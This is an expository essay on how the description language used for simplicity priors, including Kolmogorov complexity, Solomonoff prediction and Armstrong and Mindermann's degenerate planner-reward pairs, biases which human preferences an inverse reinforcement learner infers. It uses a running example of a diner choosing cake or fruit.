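# How the choice of description language biases which human preferences a learner infers

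## How a learner infers preferences and why simplicity enters

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want from what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it, and it matters to designers of AI systems because people find it hard to specify fully what a system should pursue on their behalf. Several explanations usually fit all the observed behaviour, so a learner, whether a person or a machine, needs another basis for choosing among them. Learners commonly use simplicity, giving more credence to the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. But which explanation is simpler depends on the language used to describe them.

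Suppose a canteen offers cake and fruit, and Anna takes the cake at about seven lunches in eight. Perhaps she likes cake and thinks it worth the consequences (the cake account), or perhaps she wants to keep to a diet and gives in when the cake is in front of her (the diet account). A program can predict her lunches using either account, but one that orders her groceries has to use the right one, since it should buy cake under the cake account and keep cake out of the house under the diet account.

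### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Anna's policy covers both days when there is cake and days when it has run out. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and represents what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the technique, imitating an expert and finding out what someone wants. The inferred rewards need to match the person's real preferences only in the second use, because for imitation it is enough that they improve the imitation.

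Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect rewards to behaviour through a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π, meaning that the pair reproduces the person's behaviour. The cake account pairs a competent planner with a reward function that ranks cake above fruit. In the diet account, the reward function ranks fruit higher, and the planner is biased towards whatever is close at hand. The intended pair is the compatible pair that people would judge a reasonable account of what Anna wants and how her choices depart from it.

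Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance and infers only the reward. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high β it chooses the best option nearly every time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this formula for people who are still finding out what they like, and they note that no method of this kind recovers the exact reward function. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change the ranking of options. The ambiguity between Anna's two accounts is worse because it reverses the ranking.

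Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes are often systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes random error will conclude that this person wants to smoke. The paper instead models a planner that discounts the future hyperbolically, so an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. Such a person might plan a week ahead to eat fruit, then choose cake when the time comes.

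The two accounts of Anna can predict the same behavior. In this invented example, fruit is worth 0 and β is 1. In the cake account, she does not discount (k = 0), and the cake brings 4 units of pleasure now and 2 units of regret tomorrow, so it is worth 2. In the diet account, the cake brings the same pleasure but 6 units of regret, so it leaves her 2 units worse off. But here she discounts with k = 2, which cuts tomorrow's regret to a third, so at the counter the cake seems worth 4 − 2 = 2. Both accounts therefore give her a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, of taking the cake.

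An observer might try to tell the two accounts apart by asking Anna to order ten days ahead. The cake account still gives a 0.88 probability that she orders cake, while the diet account gives slightly less than one half because both the pleasure and the regret are now far off. But even if she orders fruit, she may want the cake and order fruit only because her colleagues can see the list. Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that even a learner that knew a person's entire policy could not tell the compatible pairs apart by watching further, because every such pair reproduces that policy.

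### Equal fit leaves only the prior

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence e, its odds form is

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(e | A) / P(e | B)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under A with how probable it is under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence influences the result only through this ratio. The two accounts assign the same probability to what Anna does at each lunch, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it is still 1 after a thousand lunches. A learner that began with odds of three to one for the cake account ends with the same odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out a logarithmic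 version, where one adds instead of multiplying, and there each lunch adds zero to the log odds.

Evans and colleagues studied a case close to Anna's. A simulated diner walks through a small grid of streets that has donut shops and a vegetarian cafe. On three outings, the diner ends up at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shops. A learner that has no time-inconsistent planners among its hypotheses infers a preference for donuts and attributes the detour to noise. From the same outings, a learner that included such planners assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the cafe, and this probability rose as Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choice. Of 50 people shown the outings, 54 per cent also thought the diner preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, so an even split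 is possible.

That study used a seemingly neutral prior, which spread probability evenly over a bounded range for each parameter, including the discount rate k. But an even spread over k is uneven over 1/(1 + k), the fraction of its value that an outcome keeps after one step of delay. If someone had written the same model with that fraction as the parameter and spread probability evenly over it, they would have started from a different prior.

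Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* the basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and that a bias that helps in some circumstances does harm in others. Priors can rest on many considerations, such as whether a hypothesis is ad hoc or offers a plausible causal mechanism. Simplicity is attractive because one can try to measure it without knowing anything about the subject.

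### Measuring simplicity by length

The usual measure is the length of a description. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random number of a thousand digits with a row of a thousand 9s. Written out, the two are equally long, but "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the row of 9s completely in a few words, while the random number has no complete description much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity turns this into a definition. The complexity K of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a universal computer U:

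K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A universal computer can run any program, given a suitable encoding. There are infinitely many such computers, and the definition requires choosing one. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* fixes a single machine "once and for all" and calls it the reference machine.

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter its description, typically in proportion to 2 to the power of −K, so that each extra bit halves the weight. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions* presents this weighting as a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the maxim that favours simpler explanations. Put into Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1, it gives

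odds of the cake account over the diet account = 2^(K(diet account) − K(cake account))

If the cake account and the alternative differ in length by ten bits, the learner favours the shorter one, whichever it is, by 1,024 to 1.

### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that shows how easily such a difference in length can reverse. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. The definition of bleen swaps the two colors. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they predict different colors for any emerald first examined after t.

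An English speaker will object that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could object to "green" for the same reason, since in their language it means grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen.

| Hypothesis | Stated with "green" and "blue" | Stated with "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen |
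| All emeralds are grue | All emeralds are green if examined before t, and otherwise blue | All emeralds are grue |

Changing the vocabulary reverses which hypothesis is shorter, and the same thing happens with programs. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares an endless string of zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by ones. The unbroken string has the shorter program on a "natural" machine, but the string that switches has the shorter program on a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations are different. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) shows more generally that the relative prior probability of any finite set of hypotheses depends entirely on the description language.

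Goodman himself held that "green" is preferable to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in far more past predictions. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between the two words holds only in artificial settings, and that in real ones other facts about the world distinguish green from grue. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts that vocabulary can matter for a prediction about emeralds but expects it to matter less as the learning problem grows, because a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and then keep using it.

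Those replies are harder to apply to Anna. With emeralds, time t eventually arrives and someone can test the two hypotheses by looking at a new stone. But if two planner-reward pairs both fit a person's whole policy, no further observation of that person's behaviour can distinguish them, so any grounds for choosing between them have to come from outside the behaviour.

The choice of language can reverse which account of her behavior is shorter, provided that the two reward functions take equally long to write. Evans and colleagues write their agents as short programs, in which hyperbolic discounting takes one additional factor in one line. The cake account is a little shorter in that language because it leaves the factor out. In a language whose built-in planner already discounts the future at a typical human rate, the diet account is shorter because it can call that planner by name, while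 the cake account has to include instructions for switching the discounting off.

### What counts as a description language

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical learners use other measures of simplicity, often under other names. In the broad sense used here, a description language is whatever determines the length of each hypothesis's description or the complexity penalty it receives. In theoretical work, it is the reference machine or a programming language that serves the same purpose.

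In many practical systems, the description language is a set of features. The designer lists the properties of a situation that might matter, such as sweetness, price and calories, and the learner estimates a weight for each. A preference that is a simple combination of listed features has a short description. If none of the features relate to health, the learner cannot express Anna's diet, so it defaults to the cake account.

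A goal grammar is a set of rules for building complex goals out of simple ones, such as "get X", "avoid Y" or "get X unless Z". Goals that take few rules to build count as simple, so if a designer makes "avoid Y" a basic rule, dieting counts as a simple goal.

A neural network's architecture and starting weights, which often come from earlier training on other data, make some functions easier to learn than others. They therefore favour certain hypotheses much as a description language does, even though the network has no written vocabulary. Sterkenburg observes that researchers now regularly use Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which rests on a simplicity prior, to try to explain why deep learning works.

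The choice of description language can change which preferences a learner infers. A theorem limits the effect of changing the language, or reference machine, to a constant number of bits, but ten bits would be enough to multiply the odds between the two accounts of Anna by a thousand. The learner may also never have to choose between those accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable language, the shortest compatible pairs of planner and reward function include degenerate ones built mechanically from the policy. One such pair has a planner that ignores the reward function and takes the cake whatever Anna wants.

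## The view that changing the language costs only a constant

People who defend description length as a measure of simplicity usually accept that it depends on the language, but argue that the dependence is limited. A single translator between two languages works for every description, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length, however complicated the thing described. The initial choice of language should therefore stop mattering once a learner has seen enough data. If that reasoning carried over from predictions to preferences, the designer of a preference learner could pick any sensible language and rely on the data to correct for the choice.

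### The invariance theorem

Take two universal computers, U and V, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x on each. Because U is universal, a programmer can write a translator t for it that interprets V's programs. When U receives t followed by any V-program p, it does what V would do with p alone:

U(tp) = V(p) for every program p

Now let p be the shortest V-program for some object x, so that its length is K_V(x). The combined program tp outputs x on U, and its length is length(t) + K_V(x). The shortest U-program for x cannot be longer than this one, so

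K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(t)

A second translator s, which runs U's programs on V, gives the same inequality with the machines exchanged. Together they give the invariance theorem:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, where c is the larger of length(t) and length(s)

The constant c does not depend on x because the programmer finishes both translators before anyone chooses x. Its size depends partly on how U detects where t ends and p begins. A simple way of marking that boundary doubles the length of the translator, so the constant in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) is twice the length of the interpreter's description.

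The same reasoning applies to Anna. Suppose a language has no built-in discounting planner, and a programmer needs 40 bits (an invented figure) to define one. The programmer can then call it by name when describing any dieter, smoker or procrastinator, so each description needs to be at most about 40 bits longer than in a language with the planner built in. Aaronson's reply to the grue puzzle also relies on defining a term once and reusing it.

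### Solomonoff prediction and its error bound

Ray Solomonoff published a general theory of prediction in 1964 that puts a simplicity prior on all programs at once. Imagine feeding a universal machine an endless series of coin tosses as its program. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

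A program is minimal if removing any bits from its end would stop it from producing x. The shortest programs contribute most to the sum. The predicted probability that the next digit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

This predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. Suppose the shortest program for the sequence has K bits. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, however much of the sequence has appeared, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K). But M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each digit in turn. Taking logarithms,

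sum over all digits of −log₂(probability given to the digit that came) ≤ K

Each time the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less to the digit that comes next, the sum grows by at least 1, so this can happen at most K times in the infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a closely related bound: the total probability that the predictor assigns to wrong digits is at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K.

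Anna's lunch choices are noisy, so no program generates them exactly, but a program can compute the probability of each choice. If μ is the true probability distribution, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the differences must shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this theorem the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

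By the invariance theorem, a new machine raises K by at most c, so it also raises the limit on mistakes by at most c. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) compares the predictors more directly. Every V-program also runs on U when preceded by the translator, so U's predictor gives any string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's predictor gives it. The total on the left of the inequality above is a predictor's log loss, and this loss is at most c bits higher for U's predictor than for V's. The difference averages at most c/1,000 bits per digit over a thousand digits, and it hardly matters over a million.

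### Short data and prior knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They concede that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some machine predicts exactly that continuation. As the sequence grows, though, the predictions stop depending on the machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter add that a learner seldom has to start from a short record, because it can place its background knowledge y before the new data x and predict the continuation of yx. In the extreme case, y would contain all of science, so even a few new observations would come at the end of a very long string. They note that an ideal agent that has used Solomonoff's method from "birth" does this automatically. When the background knowledge is a partial theory, they prefer to supply y as an extra input when measuring the length of each hypothesis, and they consider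 the two methods nearly equivalent in theory.

Their example of an endlessly repeated image shows how much a prefix can help. If the image has a complexity of about a million bits, the original bound allows about a million errors. After the learner has seen the image once, a short program can copy it from the record, and the bound on future errors drops to a small number. A learner that has read a lot about people might likewise need only a short addition to describe Anna.

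Prefixing also has problems. Young warns that stringing a set of records together can introduce information that was not in any of them, for example if someone has sorted them first, and the predictor may then settle on a more complicated program than the one that generated the data. Young proposes instead keeping a prior over machines and updating it on the whole set of records. This removes the dependence on their order but still requires choosing the prior. Background knowledge must also be encoded as a string of bits. Neth notes that any real application of Solomonoff prediction depends on such an encoding, and that there are many to choose from.

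### How long real translators are

The constant can be roughly estimated from the very short interpreters that programmers have written. John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004 as a concrete language for measuring Kolmogorov complexity. *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit interpreter for the language, written in the language itself. An interpreter in the same language for Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, takes 829 bits. Tromp leaves the reverse translator, from binary lambda calculus to Brainfuck, as an exercise.

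Interpreters for binary lambda calculus are longer in more conventional languages. One is 650 bytes of C, not counting layout, according to the page of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Justine (2022) describes a 521-byte virtual machine that runs the same language. In the opposite direction, LambdaLisp, an interpreter for a full-featured version of Lisp, takes 163,654 bits of binary lambda calculus.

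| Language that the interpreter runs | Language of the interpreter | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Machine code | 4,168 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Lisp, with many features | Binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |

These lengths are upper limits on the translation constants, since someone may yet find a shorter interpreter, and a bare version of Lisp would need a much shorter one than LambdaLisp does. The lengths fit reasonably well with what Kolmogorov expected. In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he doubted that anyone could choose a single machine without being arbitrary, but supposed that estimates from different "reasonable" machines would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands".

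Hundreds of bits are negligible next to a file of several gigabytes, but not next to a short description. Tromp's program for listing the prime numbers takes only 167 bits, about a fifth of the length of the Brainfuck interpreter, so changing the language could in principle add several times the length of the description itself.

The same 829 bits is large when the data are Anna's lunches. A predictor that knows she takes the cake with probability 0.88 has an average log loss of about 0.53 bits per lunch, while one that has learned nothing and gives each option probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. The difference is about 0.47 bits, so a predictor could learn nothing for some 1,750 lunches, or seven years of working days, without violating the guarantee. An actual predictor would probably learn much sooner, because a fixed preference for cake has a short description in most languages, but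 the theorem alone does not ensure this.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem provides a constant for each pair of machines, but no single constant covers all pairs. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that any string has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because a designer can build the string into the machine. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) therefore warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and can greatly affect short strings. Young makes the corresponding point about the error bound, citing Leike and Hutter's examples of bad machines. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* suggests capping the constants by considering only machines below a certain size, but this already restricts the language and needs justification, like any other attempt to pick out natural machines.

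Real learners face a further difficulty because they only approximate Solomonoff prediction. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose log loss, averaged over sequences weighted by the prior, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η bits. On a particular process μ, the bound on squared error grows from order K(μ) to order K(μ) + η × 2^(K(μ)), and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many processes some approximation has an error that large.

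Their construction takes an opening string that the ideal predictor considers very unlikely, say one in a million, and replaces the 10,000 predictions after it with coin tosses. This adds at most a hundredth of a bit to the expected loss, because the opening almost never occurs. But on a sequence that does begin that way, the modified predictor guesses blindly 10,000 times in a row.

The choice of machine determines which openings count as unlikely. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested on processes drawn from another's. Their bound on the extra error is of the order of c for the exact predictor, as before, but c + 4^c × η for an approximate one. The multiplier on η is about a million when c is 10, and a number with 500 digits when c is 829. These are upper bounds, and a predictor may do much better, particularly if its training covers the cases that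 matter. Even so, the guarantee that a new language adds only c bits does not extend to learners with small imperfections.

Neth raises a more basic objection, which concerns whether approximate learners agree even in the limit. The case for long-run agreement among Solomonoff predictors rests on a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. If two priors give zero probability to exactly the same events, then as they take in the same data, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event almost surely shrinks to zero. Solomonoff priors meet the condition because of the translator: whatever one of them considers possible, every other gives at least some fixed fraction of that probability. ("Almost surely" allows for exceptional sequences on which they continue to differ.)

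But no program can compute a Solomonoff prior. A real learner must use a computable substitute, such as one that stops searching for short programs after a fixed time. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. Each digit of this sequence is 0 if the prior, given the earlier digits, assigns 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can generate the sequence because the prior is computable. But the prior never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives the whole infinite sequence is zero.

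Two computable priors can rule out different sequences. In Neth's simplest example, one prior treats every digit as a fair coin toss and the other gives probability one to endless zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of one half. Neither prior is a sensible approximation to Solomonoff prediction, but Neth argues that sensible approximations can fail to converge for the same reason. He cites Nielsen and Stewart's result that when one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on more of the same evidence.

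Defenders of Solomonoff prediction therefore have to choose between priors that no one can compute and computable approximations that aren't guaranteed to converge. Neth considers two ways out. One is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but then the learner makes substantive assumptions about the world, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. The other is to say that an agent really holds the Solomonoff prior and uses approximations only to report its probabilities. Neth doubts this because, plausibly, a physical system can represent and act on only a computable prior.

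The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a universal method, but less so for most preference learners, because they consider a limited set of hypotheses. If two learners work from the same list of a thousand planner-reward pairs and give each pair some positive probability, they rule out the same events. By Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, their predictions of behaviour will then converge, even if they began with very different ideas of simplicity.

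### Rival accounts must predict different data

These guarantees all concern predictions. The error bound limits how often a predictor is wrong about the next digit, and the convergence theorem compares the probabilities of possible observations. Neither limits how differently two learners can divide their credence among hypotheses that predict the same observations. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as acceptable because, they write, only the predictions matter from a purely utilitarian point of view, not the models that produce them. That is reasonable for forecasting the weather, but the program that orders Anna's groceries has to act on a model of what she wants.

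Suppose one learner gives the cake account a probability of 99 per cent and another gives it 1 per cent, and each assigns the rest to the diet account. They make the same predictions about her lunches from the start, so neither ever makes an error that the other avoids, but they order different groceries.

The outcome is different if the learners also see what Anna orders ten days ahead, because the two accounts predict different advance orders. If one account is correct, enough of these orders will outweigh any fixed advantage the language gave the other. A designer who relies on the invariance theorem therefore has to check that the rival accounts of a person's wants eventually predict different data. If both accounts fit everything the person would ever do, as Armstrong's compatible pairs do, the advantage the language gave one of them remains however long the learner watches.

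## The view that simplicity favours wrong preferences in every ordinary language

Armstrong at first thought that Kolmogorov complexity might help to choose between accounts that fit everything a person would ever do, but he then proved a theorem that suggested the opposite. He and Mindermann developed the theorem into a two-part argument. They prove that in any language that can express a few elementary operations briefly, some absurd accounts of a person are almost as short as the shortest possible account. They then argue, without a proof, that the account people would recognise as reasonable is longer than these. If both parts are right, a learner with a simplicity prior will prefer an absurd account, and switching to another ordinary language won't help.

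### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy and the environment, so its errors cannot come from a lack of data. They also work with deterministic policies, so the example of Anna has to be simplified. Suppose she faces only two situations. She always takes cake at the counter, and she always chooses fruit when she orders ten days ahead. These two choices make up her entire policy π.

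Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Whether Anna wants cake, fruit or an empty stomach, some planner maps that preference to the lunches she actually eats. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

In Armstrong's three-button example, an agent presses the first button until an outsider presses a button marked X, after which the agent presses the second. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery, which overrides what the agent wants. It might instead free the agent from a tiresome social obligation, or change which button gives it pleasure. Each reading implies a different reward function, and all three match what the agent does.

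Apart from the harmless ambiguity of scale, earlier work had identified one that arises when an observer has seen a perfectly rational agent in too few environments. Watching the agent in more of them removes it, but that remedy doesn't work when the agent's rationality is itself unknown. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

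and the learner cannot calculate it without a prior P(p) over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, rely only on this part of the result when they explain why designers fall back on imperfect proxies for human values.

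### How much a learner could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) to rule out a cautious policy that does fairly well under all reward functions. With such a policy, not knowing the reward function would matter little. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which concerns agents whose observed rewards may be distorted. For example, a house robot observes the maximum reward when it stands in the shower. A short circuit in its sensor might explain this, but if any distortion is possible, the shower reward could be genuine and the reward for baking cakes could be the faulty one.

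The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of the total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). The regret of π is the gap between its total and the best available total:

regret under R = max V(·, R) − V(π, R)

regret under −R = V(π, R) − min V(·, R)

The two regrets add up to max V(·, R) − min V(·, R), which is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. At least one of them is therefore at least half that amount. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

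The program that orders Anna's groceries cannot guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Suppose a week of cake is worth 1 to her and a week of fruit is worth −1, or the reverse. If the program always buys cake, its regret is either 0 or 2 a week, depending on which is true. If it alternates between cake and fruit, it gives her an average value of 0 a week, so its regret is 1 a week in both cases.

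This is a worst-case statement over all reward functions, including ones nobody would take seriously. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every distortion removes any connection between true and observed reward. A reviewer of the paper Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 saw little new in extending the theorem to planners, and advised them to emphasise their simplicity result. The usual way around theorems of this kind is to give simpler hypotheses more weight.

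### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three planner-reward pairs directly from the policy, without considering what the person might want.

The first pair combines an indifferent planner, p_π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This planner returns π for every reward function, so p_π(0) = π. On this account, Anna has no preferences and chooses her lunches purely out of habit.

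The second uses a greedy planner p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function R_π gives 1 for the action the policy takes in a situation and 0 for any other action. Anna is then perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.

The third pair uses the negative of a planner, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). It combines the anti-greedy planner −p_g, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with the reward function −R_π. Under this pair, Anna wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails to get what she wants.

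| Situation | Option | Does Anna take it? | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | Cake | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| At the counter | Fruit | No | 0 | 0 |
| Ordering ahead | Cake | No | 0 | 0 |
| Ordering ahead | Fruit | Yes | 1 | −1 |

The greedy planner selects the option with the higher reward under R_π, which is cake at the counter and fruit when ordering ahead. The anti-greedy planner selects the option with the lower reward under −R_π, which gives the same two results. The indifferent planner returns them without using the reward. All three planner-reward pairs reproduce Anna's policy.

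The three imply very different behaviour for the grocery program. Under the first, any basket is as good as any other. Under the second, Anna's choices are already perfect, so the program has no reason to keep cake out of the house. Under the third, it should try to reverse every choice she makes.

### Degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair can be

To show that these pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann break their construction into six basic operations.

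| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. F₁ applies f₃, f₅ and f₁ in that order. This computes the policy, wraps it in an indifferent planner and attaches the zero reward. F₂ applies f₃, f₆ and f₂ to produce the greedy pair. F₃ then applies f₄ to that result to produce the anti-greedy pair. F₄ applies only f₄ to the original pair.

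The F-complexity of a description language L is the largest number of bits that any of these four chains can add to the length of a pair:

F-complexity of L = max over all pairs (p, R) and all i of [K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)]

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. F-complexity can't be negative, because applying F₄ twice restores the original pair. If the first application shortens a pair's description, the second lengthens it by the same amount.

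By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs in a c-reasonable language lie within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with the policy. The proof starts with the shortest compatible pair, which has length m. Applying F₁ to it gives (p_π, 0), whose length is at most m + c. Since (p_π, 0) is also compatible with the policy, its length is at least m. The same reasoning with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two pairs.

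Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair. If (p, R) is the intended pair, then (−p, −R) is also compatible, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Applying F₄ to either pair gives the other, and neither step can add more than c bits. Their lengths therefore differ by at most c:

|K_L(−p, −R) − K_L(p, R)| ≤ c

Suppose the intended account is that Anna is on a diet. Her reward function ranks fruit above cake, and her planner follows that ranking when she orders ahead but picks cake at the counter whatever the ranking is. In the negated account, her reward function ranks cake above fruit. She still picks cake at the counter, but when she orders ahead she chooses fruit, the option she likes less. Few people would believe this of anyone, yet in a c-reasonable language the negated account takes at most c bits more to write than the intended one.

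Armstrong argues in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that this trick does not discredit simplicity in fields such as physics. A physicist could also negate two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, but nobody would need to choose between general relativity and a rival with exactly the same predictions, because either would serve. The grocery program, however, does have to choose between explanations that make the same predictions.

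Both propositions hold for every c-reasonable language, but how strong they are depends on c. Any universal language has some finite F-complexity, because a fixed program can carry out each chain on whatever pair another program produces. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small in a reasonable language because, for example, f₄ is a double negation and the greedy planner's search for the highest reward is a short loop in most programming languages. In binary lambda calculus, f₅ takes only seven bits, since it ignores its second input and returns the first. But they leave to intuition how low c must be for a language to count as reasonable. The NeurIPS reviewer had asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant in the submitted version, and the published version doesn't give one. That leaves open how strongly a language may favour the intended pair over its negation.

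### Other ways of measuring simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which might seem to favour the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner has to look up the reward of every available action, and R_π runs the policy each time to check whether the action matches. With 1,000 actions, the policy runs 1,000 times to produce one choice.

Two standard measures add a charge for time. Levin's Kt, as defined in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), is the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. KT adds the running time itself. In the version used in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), the machine answers questions about single bits of the object, and the time charged is the limit for each answer. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt both measures to pairs:

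Kt(p, R) = min [length of p's program + length of R's program + log t]

KT(p, R) = min [length of p's program + length of R's program + t]

where t is the time the two programs take to produce the policy together. Running the policy 1,000 times adds only about ten bits to Kt, but it multiplies the time charge in KT by a thousand.

The indifferent planner avoids the problem because it doesn't use its reward function. It runs the policy once, so its pair scores about the same as the policy alone under either measure. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also have to assume that planners can read the reward function's source code. They can then modify the greedy planner so that it first checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it returns. Otherwise it searches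 as before. The modified planner always makes the same choices as the original, only faster. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, but the indifferent pair alone shows that penalising running time doesn't rule out degenerate pairs. It doesn't rule out the negated pair either, since two changes of sign take almost no time.

Another proposal is to measure the simplicity of only one half of the pair. If only the reward function counts, the indifferent pair scores best, because no reward function is simpler than zero everywhere. If only the planner counts, no pair scores better than the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

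Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three. But someone can divide the situations into two groups by a simple rule, then use the indifferent pair for one group and the greedy pair for the other. In Anna's case, they could treat her choice at the counter as wanted and her advance orders as habit, and conclude that she wants cake, or do the reverse and conclude that she wants fruit. Both options split the complexity evenly between planner and reward, so requiring balance doesn't help to choose between them.

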